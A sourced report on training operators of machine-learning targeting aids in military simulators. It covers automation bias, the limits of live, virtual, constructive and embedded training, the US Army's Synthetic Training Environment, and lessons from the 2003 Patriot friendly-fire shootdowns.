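# Simulator training for operators of machine-learning weapon systems

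## What a weapon trainer simulates and what it has to teach

A weapon trainer is a simulator on which operators practise before they use the real weapon. Such trainers mostly teach operators where the controls are, how the weapon responds and what to do when a part breaks. In a learned weapon system, a model trained on data detects, classifies or tracks targets. In recent US Army prototypes, the model serves as a targeting aid that proposes or labels targets, and a human operator decides whether to fire. The aid is sometimes wrong, and the Army relies on the operator to notice. A trainer for such a weapon therefore also has to teach operators what the aid's mistakes look like, which is a harder lesson because those mistakes are difficult to reproduce.

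### From sensor to trigger

The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS), a prototype for tank gunners that the US Army showed to reporters in October 2020, covers every step from sensing to firing. As C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020) describes it, an infrared sensor on top of the turret turns constantly and scans the ground. A machine-learning model searches the pictures for threats and sends an image of each one to a touchscreen. The images line up along the left edge, while the main part of the screen shows where the gun points. When the gunner touches an image, the gun swings onto that target, and the fire-control system recommends the ammunition and either a single shot or a burst. The gunner can then pull the trigger, change the settings first, or disengage. The process can take seconds, and an Army video claimed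 that a gunner could engage three targets in the time it currently takes to engage one. The Army has since tested ATLAS on its M1 Abrams tank, where commanders still select the targets, according to TWZ's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*.

For Breaking Defense's *One touch, one kill* (2020), a reporter tried the console and found dummies of enemy infantry and vehicles in the left-hand column, along with one real pickup truck. The model had picked all of them as valid targets. An infrared close-up of a pickup does not show whose it is, so the gunner has to work that out. The gunner also has to watch the ground for targets the model misses, because they never appear in the column.

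Some aids also show how confident the model is. In November 2025 the Army's 4th Infantry Division ran recognition software on a drone's video feed during an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado. The division's commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said in Breaking Defense's *'That's a tank'* (2025) that the software leaves some cases for a human to decide and marks others as very confident detections, which a human then reviews and takes forward. The model calculates these confidence scores itself, and a score of 90 percent does not guarantee that it is right nine times in ten, especially in conditions missing from its training data.

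The operator need not sit in a vehicle. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes the drone version, in which a small aircraft searches an area by itself and a soldier chooses which of its detections to nominate for attack. The Maven Smart System is headquarters software. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* explains that Maven uses computer vision to help soldiers identify and choose targets in data from many sensors, and that the request to strike goes to the chain of command for approval.

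These systems are at different stages of deployment. The head of the drone program told Lafontaine in August 2025 that the Army had not yet fielded aided target recognition. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) reported that in December 2025 the manufacturer BAE Systems was still preparing to try it on Bradley fighting vehicles at Army exercises. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites reports that US Central Command has already used Maven extensively against Iran.

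### The same chain in a simulator

The Army built a simulated ATLAS alongside the real one to get soldiers' opinions of the design early. It was not meant for training, but it contains most of what a trainer needs. C4ISRNET's *Mixed-reality systems can bring soldier feedback into development earlier than ever before* (2020) describes a simulated operator console with a seat behind tall blue walls, a copy of the touchscreen, a 3D-printed copy of the hand controller, and a headset in which soldiers see the gunner's station together with their own hands.

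A trainer needs a scene behind its console, which is a computer model of terrain, vehicles, people and weather. A sensor simulation turns the scene into the picture an infrared camera would deliver, and a simulated aid marks targets in that picture. The instructor picks the scenario, changes the conditions and watches from a separate station. Afterwards the instructor and trainee review the recording, compare what the aid showed with what was there, and find the moments when the trainee should have doubted the aid. The Army's staff did a version of this with more than 40 soldiers. They fed in the battlefield data, measured how the soldiers performed with perfect and less accurate data, and interviewed them at the end.

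The simulated ATLAS contained no recognition model. "We're not using the actual algorithm," said Christopher May of the C5ISR Center, one of the two Army centers that developed ATLAS. "We're controlling how the algorithm performs." That is a sensible simplification for evaluating a touchscreen. In a trainer, however, the people who write the exercise would also decide what mistakes the aid makes, and trainees would learn to expect those mistakes whether or not the real model makes them. A trainer could instead run the fielded model on computer-generated imagery, but the model may make different mistakes on real imagery in the field.

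### Written rules and learned recognition

Automated weapons are much older than machine learning, and the vast majority of AI in weapons is still rule-based, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026). In a rule-based recognizer, engineers write the test for a target. For example, an air-defense computer might label as a missile anything that flies faster than a set speed and descends more steeply than a set angle. Such automation can fail badly, as it did when Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But an engineer can read the rule, work out that a diving jet would satisfy it, and tell the instructor to include one in the exercise. The contrast with learned systems is big, but it is one of degree, because large rule-based programs also surprise the engineers who write them.

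Developers build a learned recognizer by collecting sensor images, labeling the objects in them, and running a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its answers match the labels. The result is a very long list of numbers that no one can read as a rule, and what the network can recognize depends on the images used to train it. At Fort Carson, the division spent a week training its model on old vehicles that its artillery uses as range targets, which Ellis called "hulks" in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). A model trained that way may find those wrecks very well, but that does not show how well it would find a crewed tank with a hot engine under snowy trees.

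*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes a similar scenario, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Such errors cluster where training data were sparse. More data helps up to a point, but Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) note in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* that complex, changing surroundings can be difficult or impossible to capture fully in any training set. War makes this worse because the enemy tries to disguise itself. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who expects the battlefield will always vary more than the limited sample developers use to build and verify a system.

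It is unclear how far anyone can foresee these errors. In a statement from UNIDIR, the same institute, Holland Michel calls the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". In *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue that errors that look nonsensical to a person are predictable once one considers how the models work. Both can be right, because a developer may know that the training set has almost no snow and expect trouble in snow, without being able to say which snowy picture the model will misread or what it will mistake the object for.

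The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components, so people who build a trainer will not have a complete list of the system's errors to simulate. It is more realistic to teach operators under which conditions they should doubt the system.

### How people misuse an aid, and how training can make it worse

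Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing an event or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission. A driver makes an error of commission by turning into a street closed for roadworks because the navigation screen shows the route going that way.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, like a driver who stops reading road signs because the navigation has been right all year. It can go on for months without causing harm. A review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found it in both experts and novices when several tasks competed for their attention. The review also concluded that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. There would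 be little point in building these simulators if that held for every kind of training. Practice with an aid that visibly makes mistakes is more than simple practice, and the review is older than today's learned aids, but given its findings, anyone who says that a trainer helps needs evidence.

The goal of training is calibrated reliance, which means accepting the aid's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A calibrated driver follows a navigation device's detour around a traffic jam but ignores its suggestion to turn into a closed street. A driver who distrusts the device and switches it off avoids the closed street but gets stuck in the jam. Rejecting good advice in this way is also a failure, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

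The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real data that changes how a model behaves. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner whose software learned about floors from computer-drawn rooms may stop at a real shadow. People can't reliably judge the gap by eye, because a rendered picture that looks crude to them can leave the model's answers unchanged, while one that looks perfect can disrupt them.

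Negative training leaves people performing worse in operation than no training would have. Someone who learned to type on a keyboard with two keys swapped will hit the wrong one without looking, while a beginner would look down first. An example from aviation is American Airlines flight 587, which crashed in 2001. Investigators found that parts of the airline's pilot training contributed to the crash.

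### Errors in the wrong places

How useful a weapon trainer is depends on whether it can reproduce the sensor conditions that make a real model fail. If it can't, the difference between simulated and real imagery may leave operators falsely confident.

Training can go wrong if the simulated aid fails too rarely or too obviously. Trainees who see only one error in a week of exercises learn that checking is wasted effort. If the only errors are absurd, such as a cow labeled "tank", they learn that a glance is enough to catch an error.

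A simulated aid can also fail often enough and subtly enough but under the wrong conditions, which is much harder to spot from the instructor station. Suppose the real model loses vehicles around dusk, when metal and soil reach the same temperature and infrared contrast fades, while the simulated aid errs mostly in rain. Graduates of that course will have excellent simulator scores, but they will double-check the aid in rain and trust it at dusk.

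An experiment with soldiers shows how easily this could happen. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022) describes how Army researchers and their partners had 41 active-duty soldiers guard a virtual checkpoint and tell friend from enemy by camouflage pattern. A program simulating the aid made the highlight around the approaching soldier jitter every quarter of a second. It also gave each civilian a one-in-three chance of a false highlight, so three or four civilians were usually highlighted at once. The study compared styles of highlighting and found that the style made little difference to accuracy. Random false alarms do no harm in such a comparison, but in training they would teach operators that the aid is unreliable about civilians in general, without teaching them when it is likely to be wrong.

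Gardony and colleagues later reused the checkpoint with 36 soldiers and added a threat score, which the program made more accurate as the figure came closer. With only a plain box around the figure, soldiers were cautious about calling a clearly marked figure an enemy, which the researchers attributed to military training against friendly fire. When the display included the score, that caution disappeared for figures that started far away but persisted for near ones. The researchers think this shows that people rely on the aid more when they can see less for themselves. The analysis covered only 29 soldiers in a game-like task. But a real detector also has the fewest pixels to work with at long range, so operators may rely on it most at the distances where it is least reliable.

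### What kinds of evidence exist

Much of the evidence on such trainers is indirect and comes from investigations of accidents with older automated weapons, flight simulators, laboratory studies of people using imperfect aids, and technical tests of recognition models. A fair amount of research now also studies military personnel themselves, and it does not show soldiers simply obeying the machine.

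The largest of these studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. It tested a realistic reconstruction of a targeting support system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports that participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially where a strike risked high collateral damage, and that features explaining the recommendations reduced it. After experiments in realistic simulations, the Australian Army Research Centre likewise warns against assuming that people will give any weight to an aid's data.

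Kahn and colleagues compared 236 West Point cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft by wing and tail shape within seconds, received advice that was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9 percent of the easier trials, while the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both groups failed to follow correct advice about 45 percent of the time, although Kahn and colleagues caution that people who kept their answer may have been sure of it. The study could not measure errors of omission, such as a gunner overlooking a tank that the model missed.

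The evidence for automation bias also depends on who takes part in a study. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not, and the evidence was much weaker where experts did a task from their own work. Results from paid online volunteers may therefore overstate the bias among trained gunners.

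Few studies examine operators working with a machine-learning weapon that makes its own errors. In the cadet study and the checkpoint experiments, the researchers or their program decided when the aid would be wrong. Kahn and colleagues describe behavioral research on automation bias in military settings as limited. Militaries are not open about performance problems, as GCSP points out, so outside researchers seldom have a record of a fielded model's errors to check a trainer against.

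## Choosing the training setting: live, virtual, constructive and embedded

Militaries sort training by how much of it is real. In live training, real people use real equipment. In virtual training, real people use simulators. In constructive training, officers command simulated people using simulated equipment. Embedded training puts the simulator inside the real vehicle, so a crew fights a simulated battle at its own controls. Each setting replaces different steps between the scene and the operator's screen, so each exposes operators to different mistakes by a targeting aid.

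### What each setting shows and hides

Only live training gives the aid real sensor data to work on. In the 4th Infantry Division's drone trial at Fort Carson, any mistakes came from the software itself, and nobody had to model the dust or the heat haze. Live exercises also produce far more aerial video than they used to. *How the Army's training 'crucible' bases are changing* (White, 2026) reports that a brigade on a 14-day exercise at Hohenfels, Germany, used to fly about 400 drones, and that the latest brigade flew almost 2,000.

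Instructors cannot control when an aid makes real errors in a live exercise. Suppose an aid misses one vehicle in 50, at random, and a gunner meets 30 vehicles. The chance that the aid finds all 30 is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent, so more than half the gunners would finish the exercise without experiencing a miss. The others may not know that they had one. Army training centers already track the positions of soldiers and vehicles during exercises, so instructors could identify misses afterwards by comparing those tracks with the aid's log, though this would not reveal misses of anything that carried no tracker.

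Live training also has too few enemy vehicles to practice on. PEO STRI (2025), the office that buys the Army's simulators, was working on replicas of enemy armored vehicles and on kits that change how a vehicle looks. Such a kit may convince a soldier with binoculars, but an infrared model could still respond to the engine underneath, which remains where the original manufacturer put it. Operators would then learn the errors the aid makes on disguised vehicles rather than on real enemy ones.

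A virtual trainer solves both problems. The instructor can put an enemy tank at 2,500 meters at dusk, show the same scene to every gunner in the battalion, and know what was there. But the picture is artificial, which matters even when a script decides where the aid errs. To catch a wrong label, the gunner has to notice something in the picture that contradicts it, such as wheels where there should be tracks. If the rendering omits or exaggerates such clues, gunners don't practise spotting them as they appear in the field.

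Virtual trainers can also go unused. One device cost $12 million but ran for only 435 of the 33,222 hours it was available in fiscal 2015, according to FedScoop's report on a 2016 audit by GAO, the congressional watchdog. Soldiers who had used it found live training more effective, and one base had no qualified instructors for it. GAO told the Army to define how it analyzes the effectiveness of such devices. The audit predates today's aids, but the staffing problem would be worse for a trainer that teaches operators about machine error, because its instructors must be able to explain why the machine was wrong.

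Constructive simulations usually have no sensor picture. When a simulated tank comes within range of a simulated scout, the computer typically checks whether a hill stands between them, looks up the probability of detection for that sensor, distance and weather, and draws a random number to decide whether the scout detects the tank. That is good enough for training commanders and staffs, who mostly work from reports.

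However, a simple table of this kind misrepresents machine error by treating each miss as independent. Suppose the probability of detection is 0.9 and the computer draws separately for each tank. Out of ten tanks, the aid misses one on average, and a second search leaves only 1 percent of tanks unfound. A learned model that fails on snow-covered netting may miss all ten if they are under it, and miss them again on the second search. A staff that trained on the table would think two searches had cleared the area. Designers can add an entry for snow-covered netting, but only if somebody has tested the model on it.

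### What gets lost when the settings are linked

Militaries link the settings mostly to make up for a shortage of players. A battalion in the field can fight alongside crews in simulators, against a computer-run enemy brigade. Under Distributed Interactive Simulation, a standard militaries have used since the 1990s, each simulator sends short messages about the vehicles it controls. A message gives the vehicle's type, position, direction and speed, and some coded details of its appearance, such as whether it is on fire. Every receiving simulator then draws the vehicle from its own library of models and on its own copy of the terrain, so the linked settings hardly ever exchange images.

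Most of the sensor detail is lost at that point. A real tank enters the virtual world as little more than a position and a type, without its mud or the heat of a recently stopped engine, so the gunner in the simulator sees the standard tank model from the simulator's library. A constructive tank may never have had such details, so the receiving simulator has to generate them, and a company of 14 tanks can appear with identical heat patterns.

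A simulated tank gives off no heat for a real camera to record, so the aid in a live vehicle can't detect it unless someone adds it to the video. Exercise staff can also put a detection directly on the operator's screen, but this bypasses the aid.

*Reality Check* (Marino, 2025) describes a prototype for training forward observers, the soldiers who direct mortar and artillery fire. The observer wears a headset that replaces the real view entirely with three-dimensional terrain, showing live, virtual and constructive forces at their exact locations. This is a sensible way to practise calling in fire, but even the live soldiers appear as computer graphics, so an aid that worked from this view would have no real sensor data to misread.

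Better graphics in the receiving simulator help only partly, because the game engine has to make up any details that the sending simulation doesn't provide. Halldale Group's *Game Engines Meet Army Simulation at I/ITSEC* describes a 2025 pilot in which a contractor connected a virtual world for testing robots, built in the commercial game engine Unreal, to OneSAF, the Army's constructive simulation for brigades and smaller units. The contractor wanted to add visual detail while keeping OneSAF's scale.

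Linked simulators can also contradict each other. PEO STRI, now the Capability Program Executive Simulation, Training, Test and Threat (CPE ST3), is planning the Army's next LVC system. The unsolved problems in its *Training and Simulation Industry Symposium 2026* (2026) include delays, mismatched terrain and ensuring a "fair fight", in which nobody wins because of a difference between simulators. If one simulator puts a tank on a ridge and another puts it behind the ridge, a trainee may blame an aid for a miss that the mismatch caused.

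### The US Army's Synthetic Training Environment

The Synthetic Training Environment (STE) is the Army's program to merge live, virtual, constructive and game-based training into one system. According to Marino, the Army started it in 2017, aiming for a first usable version by 2021 and the full system by 2023. In July 2025, soldiers were training with some features while the rest were still in development.

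Research funding for the U.S. Army's Synthetic Training Environment has grown well beyond the 2019 plan. The Army's *Synthetic Training Environment Refinement & Prototyping* (2019) lists $334.8 million in total planned research spending, with less than $8 million a year from fiscal 2023. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026) lists the same budget line at $110.9 million in fiscal 2025, $176.7 million in 2026 and a request of $219.1 million for 2027. The 2027 request alone is about two-thirds of the total planned in 2019, and it excludes procurement. Some of the growth probably pays for new work, because the program's constructive part began only around 2024.

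PEO STRI describes One World Terrain as a three-dimensional map of the globe and says the Training Simulation Software runs simulated battles for units from squad to brigade. A targeting aid that makes mistakes would have to run on top of these two, but PEO STRI doesn't mention one in either description.

The Reconfigurable Virtual Collective Trainer comes closest to an operator's station. It gives helicopter and vehicle crews only the hardware they need to practise gunnery and maneuver together. *Soldiers test new synthetic training environment* (Novogradac, 2024) shows a tank loader in virtual-reality goggles behind a replica machine gun at Fort Cavazos (now Fort Hood), Texas. In 2025 PEO STRI was still working to get the trainer accredited so that the Army could retire two older ones. The trainer's description covers the controls but includes no mention of a targeting aid.

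Next Generation Constructive is for commanders and their staffs. It runs in the cloud and will replace older constructive simulations (Ryan, 2026, *CPE ST3 Welcomes New Product Manager for Next Generation Constructive*). PEO STRI planned to have it ready for a corps-level exercise in the last quarter of 2026. It would be the place to teach staffs about clustered errors like the ten missed tanks, but neither Ryan nor PEO STRI mentions such training.

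The live part consists of training weapons and sensors that soldiers wear, and CPE ST3 scheduled the first deliveries to a training center for July to September 2026. This part may come to use learned recognition to score hits. Soldiers in mock battles now shoot at each other with lasers, and Marwane Bahbaz, the office's chief technology officer, told Marino that it was investing in computer vision as a possible replacement. Such a system might mistake a bush for a soldier and award a false hit. Soldiers would learn from this that the scoring is unreliable, but nothing about the aid in their vehicle.

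The Army's public descriptions of these parts do not mention simulating the errors of machine-learning aids. The closest is a goal in CPE ST3's June 2026 briefing to simulate advanced sensor systems "and their data outputs". Those outputs could include false alarms, but CPE ST3 doesn't say so. The office mostly discusses using AI to play the enemy, write scenarios and assess performance. In 2025 it issued a joint request for information on AI in training with Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for delivering AI to sensors, and received 82 responses. Linchpin could supply real models and records of their failures.

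There is still time to add such a requirement, because much of the virtual part is unsettled. In June 2026 CPE ST3 asked industry for information about the virtual software and planned to award a contract between October and December. In *CPE ST3 Redefining Risk and Innovation Through Its People* (Marino, 2026), Bahbaz describes an earlier effort to modernize virtual trainers. He says that the first attempt "didn't work after about a year", and that the second ran into more delays because the requirements were too rigid. Marino doesn't name the program.

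The offices in charge have also changed. PEO STRI became CPE ST3 on February 6, 2026, and came under the Army's executive for command and control the same day, according to *Program Executive Officer Simulation, Training and Instrumentation (PEO STRI) Redesignated Capability Program* (CPE ST3, 2026). On March 12, a new Project Manager Simulation replaced two offices that closed that day, CPE ST3 (2026) announced. One of them, Project Manager Synthetic Environment, had run most of the STE.

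In August the Army transferred operational control of its virtual training systems office to the executive for combat sustainment. Administrative control was due to follow on October 1, according to Halldale Group's *US Army Realigns Virtual Training Office Under Reform* (2026). The office began in 1978 with trainers for tank crews. Its transfer could make it harder to build a trainer for a tank's targeting aid, which may now need cooperation between the virtual training office, the office that owns the shared simulation software and the office that owns the aid.

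### Simulators inside the vehicle

Army leaders increasingly want to do without separate simulators. *Army Moving Toward ‘Embedded Training’ to Blend Live, Simulated Exercises* (Magnuson, 2026) reports a talk by Amit Kapadia, a chief engineer at CPE ST3, who said commanders want training "embedded in the cockpit, embedded within the ground platform". For a new assault helicopter, that means getting digital models of its avionics and linking the trainer to sensors and command systems. Kapadia said the office was still working out how to do this.

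In September 2026 BAE Systems OneArc announced a US Army contract to fit its embedded trainer to a platoon of combat vehicles at Fort Hood. Halldale Group's *Army Combat Vehicles Get First Embedded Trainer* calls the system the first commercially available embedded trainer in a US Army combat vehicle. Crews will start with precision gunnery, and the company says later phases can extend to whole platoons. Most public information about the system comes from BAE, and none of it concerns target recognition, although BAE was also preparing to try recognition software on Bradleys.

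Building a simulator into the real vehicle would make sense. A vehicle with a targeting aid already has the aid's current software and the display that the crew will use in combat, whereas a separate simulator needs a copy of the software, which can become outdated when developers retrain the model. An embedded trainer could replay recordings of scenes in which the aid failed, or feed rendered imagery to the aid itself. Showing rendered imagery in a real turret would not make it more realistic, though. Embedded training also ties up a vehicle, and engineers have to make certain that a practice shot can't fire the gun.

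### China and Britain

Other armed forces are also linking live and simulated training. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026) is an eyewitness account of an exercise in which a brigade of China's rocket force, which operates the country's land-based missiles, defended a position against a drone. The brigade's system mirrors live troops into a virtual battlefield, where an AI-driven enemy attacks them. The commander declared that the target's identity was confirmed and its threat level was high, and a team began to jam it. The exercise controllers then announced that the jamming had failed, and the drone kept approaching while a vehicle's gunsight tracked it.

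The brigade introduced the system because soldiers felt its earlier simulations were like a video game and lacked the pressure of a real battle. Training on the system evidently includes equipment failure, which controllers report to the trainees. But the failure was in the jammer, and nobody questioned the identification of the target. This practice prepares a crew for a device that visibly stops working, but a targeting aid can be wrong while appearing to work normally.

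The British Army's Pegasus Athena exercise linked three simulators for the first time, with more than 300 soldiers taking part over three days. Soldiers found targets in one simulator and called in fire through another, while the third recorded events and supported drone pilots. The effects of the fire appeared in all three. Halldale Group's *British Army Tests Integrated Live Virtual Training* lists the benefits as lower cost and saved ammunition, and doesn't mention a targeting aid.

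### Combining the settings

For training on machine error, live exercises are probably most useful for collecting real failures. Instructors can then recreate these in a virtual or embedded trainer, where they can stop the scene and repeat it. Constructive simulation suits the staffs who receive the aid's reports.

Published costs are hard to compare because they cover different things. PEO STRI set a ceiling of $360 million for modernizing targets on live ranges over eight years, and estimated a six-year contract for OneSAF at $127 million. The ratings in the table are therefore rough judgments.

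| Setting | What it can teach about machine error | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | How the real aid behaves on real sensor data | High, for ranges, vehicles, fuel and staff | Few errors per trainee and few real enemy vehicles |
| Virtual | How to check the aid in chosen conditions, with repeats | Medium; $12 million for the device in the 2016 audit | Artificial imagery |
| Constructive | How a staff should handle wrong or missing reports | Low per exercise once the software exists | Usually no sensor picture, and errors that don't cluster as real ones do |
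| Embedded | How to check the aid at the crew's own controls, with its current software | No public price for the Fort Hood kits; uses vehicle time | Artificial imagery, and little experience so far |

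## Setting the training goal: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Before designers add machine errors to any of these settings, they have to decide what operators should be able to do by the end of the course. The best-documented case is Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defense system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews whom the Army had trained to trust Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Several inquiries examined how those crews had practised, so trainers can work backwards from each mistake to the skill that might have prevented it.

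### A weapon that can fire by itself

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van with a small crew, and a battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The computer follows each object the radar picks up, called a track, and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. An operator has to authorize every shot in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode Patriot fires unless an operator stops it.

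John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot works in a lower and more crowded part of the sky, and that the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the Scuds left too little time for a person to handle each step. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite Army guidance from 2002 that made automatic mode the default.

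### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado's flight profile met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile as it began its descent. A symbol on a battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched a missile in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed, and it killed both men in the Tornado.

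Several things had already gone wrong by then. The criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the aircrew had no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

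The RAF's board of inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on identifying false alarms.

It is unclear how long the crew could have waited. The Ministry of Defence puts the time they had to decide at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the U.S. Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The difference matters for exercise design because an operator can query the track and call the neighboring battery in a minute, but has time for little more than a habitual response in ten seconds.

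### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again, so units put their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher back to ready.

On April 2, Patriot reported a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, who ran the air battle from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become available fired. Patriot's newest missile has its own seeker, which searches for the target as the missile gets close. The seeker found no ballistic missile, but it did find an F/A-18 that Navy Lt. Nathan White was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk, and the missile killed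 him.

Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the director had not stopped the engagement after launch. Hawley considers that unfair and says the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

US Central Command's investigation placed more blame on the soldiers. It found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, according to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Both accounts could be true if units had habitually departed from the written procedures. The published summary, which appeared more than 20 months after the shootdown (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*), does not say which procedures the soldiers violated.

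### Two shots in eleven

US Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft in the war, so 18 percent of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. However, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. Patriot therefore shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties.

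A crew needs to understand how a classifier that rarely mislabels aircraft can still produce many false missile symbols. If a classifier mislabeled one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would produce about eight false missiles over 41,000 flights, alongside the nine real ones. Nearly half the missile symbols would be false, even though the classifier gets aircraft right 99.98 percent of the time. An operator who has heard only the 99.98 percent figure will trust the symbol far too much.

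The Defense Science Board made a similar point, putting the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to 1 and saying that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which did not occur in this war. Exercises can easily get the ratio wrong too. A crew that spends its simulator hours fighting off missile raids learns that a missile symbol nearly always means a missile.

### What carries over to learned systems

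Patriot's classifier was rule-based, so the case is no evidence of how often a learned weapon system errs, or under which conditions.

Errors are also easier to foresee in a system that follows written rules than in one that uses machine learning. The Army had seen Patriot misclassify tracks in a series of operational tests before the war, but Hawley found in 2007 that operator training never covered these errors.

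The Patriot operator's position does resemble that of someone operating a machine-learning weapon system. A machine supplies a label, time is short, and everyone around the operator trusts the machine. A tank gunner with a targeting aid has one advantage in being able to look at the infrared picture behind the label, while Patriot's crew mostly had symbols. The F/A-18 case may be the most relevant, because it began with interference in a sensor and ended with an officer misunderstanding a mode, and both could happen just as easily with a learned classifier.

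### What the crews had learned

In 2004 Maj. Gen. Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air defense center at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how a crew could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and fall reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train.

The team found that the culture of Patriot units emphasized "trusting the system without question". Hawley had expected this. After the 1991 war he drafted a paper on what happens when automation turns operators into supervisors, and Hawley, Mares and Giammanco published a version of it as *The Human Side of Automation* (2005). They argue that supervisors tend to lose track of the situation and that their skills decay from lack of use. Yet after 1991, according to Hawley, the Army reduced both the experience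 of its crews and the training they received.

The Army's board of inquiry criticized the training for emphasizing "rote drills" at the expense of judgment, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. The board's reports are classified, but Hawley's team made these remarks public by quoting them. Drills work well for teaching soldiers to set up a launcher, because the steps are always the same, but an air battle has no fixed order of steps. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, warn that a trainee could pass every task on the checklist and still have no idea how to fight an air battle.

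They also compared how long different organizations prepare people for such work:

| Job | Preparation | Time to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 4 months of Patriot training, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant (enlisted) | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as 4 months in a unit | About 9 months |
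| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | Operator courses and duty as an enlisted soldier, officer training, a year in a unit with extensive simulator practice, then a tactics course | At least 31 months |
| US en route air traffic controller | 4 months at an academy, then 2 to 3 years of apprenticeship | 28 to 40 months |

The gap is large, but the comparison doesn't show that longer preparation prevents shootdowns, because it includes no error rates. The Israeli figure also counts time as a junior soldier and in general officer training, and the US figures are estimates from conversations with experts. Hawley and colleagues themselves say neither Israel nor the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which trains the controllers, necessarily has the right answer. The Ministry of Defence described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, so a longer course of the same drills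 would probably have changed little.

Israeli trainees and FAA controllers get a long period of practice before they take full responsibility, which US crews mostly lacked. A new Israeli control officer does not serve on a crew that answers real alerts. The FAA's academy has about two instructors for every student, one coaching while the other checks skills. US units often let crews play through a scenario without close supervision, and a crew that gets a decision right by luck may never find out that it was luck.

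### Surprises, and why they wear out

The full Defense Science Board report is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote its main recommendation on training. The board recommended that Patriot simulations include confusing and complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", meaning events the crew has not been warned about. An example would be a false missile track that appears while friendly jets are flying home.

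Hawley and colleagues agree, but they warn against simply copying the events of 2003 into exercises. They draw on the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, who in 1986 gave three reasons why training may not prepare people for extreme situations.

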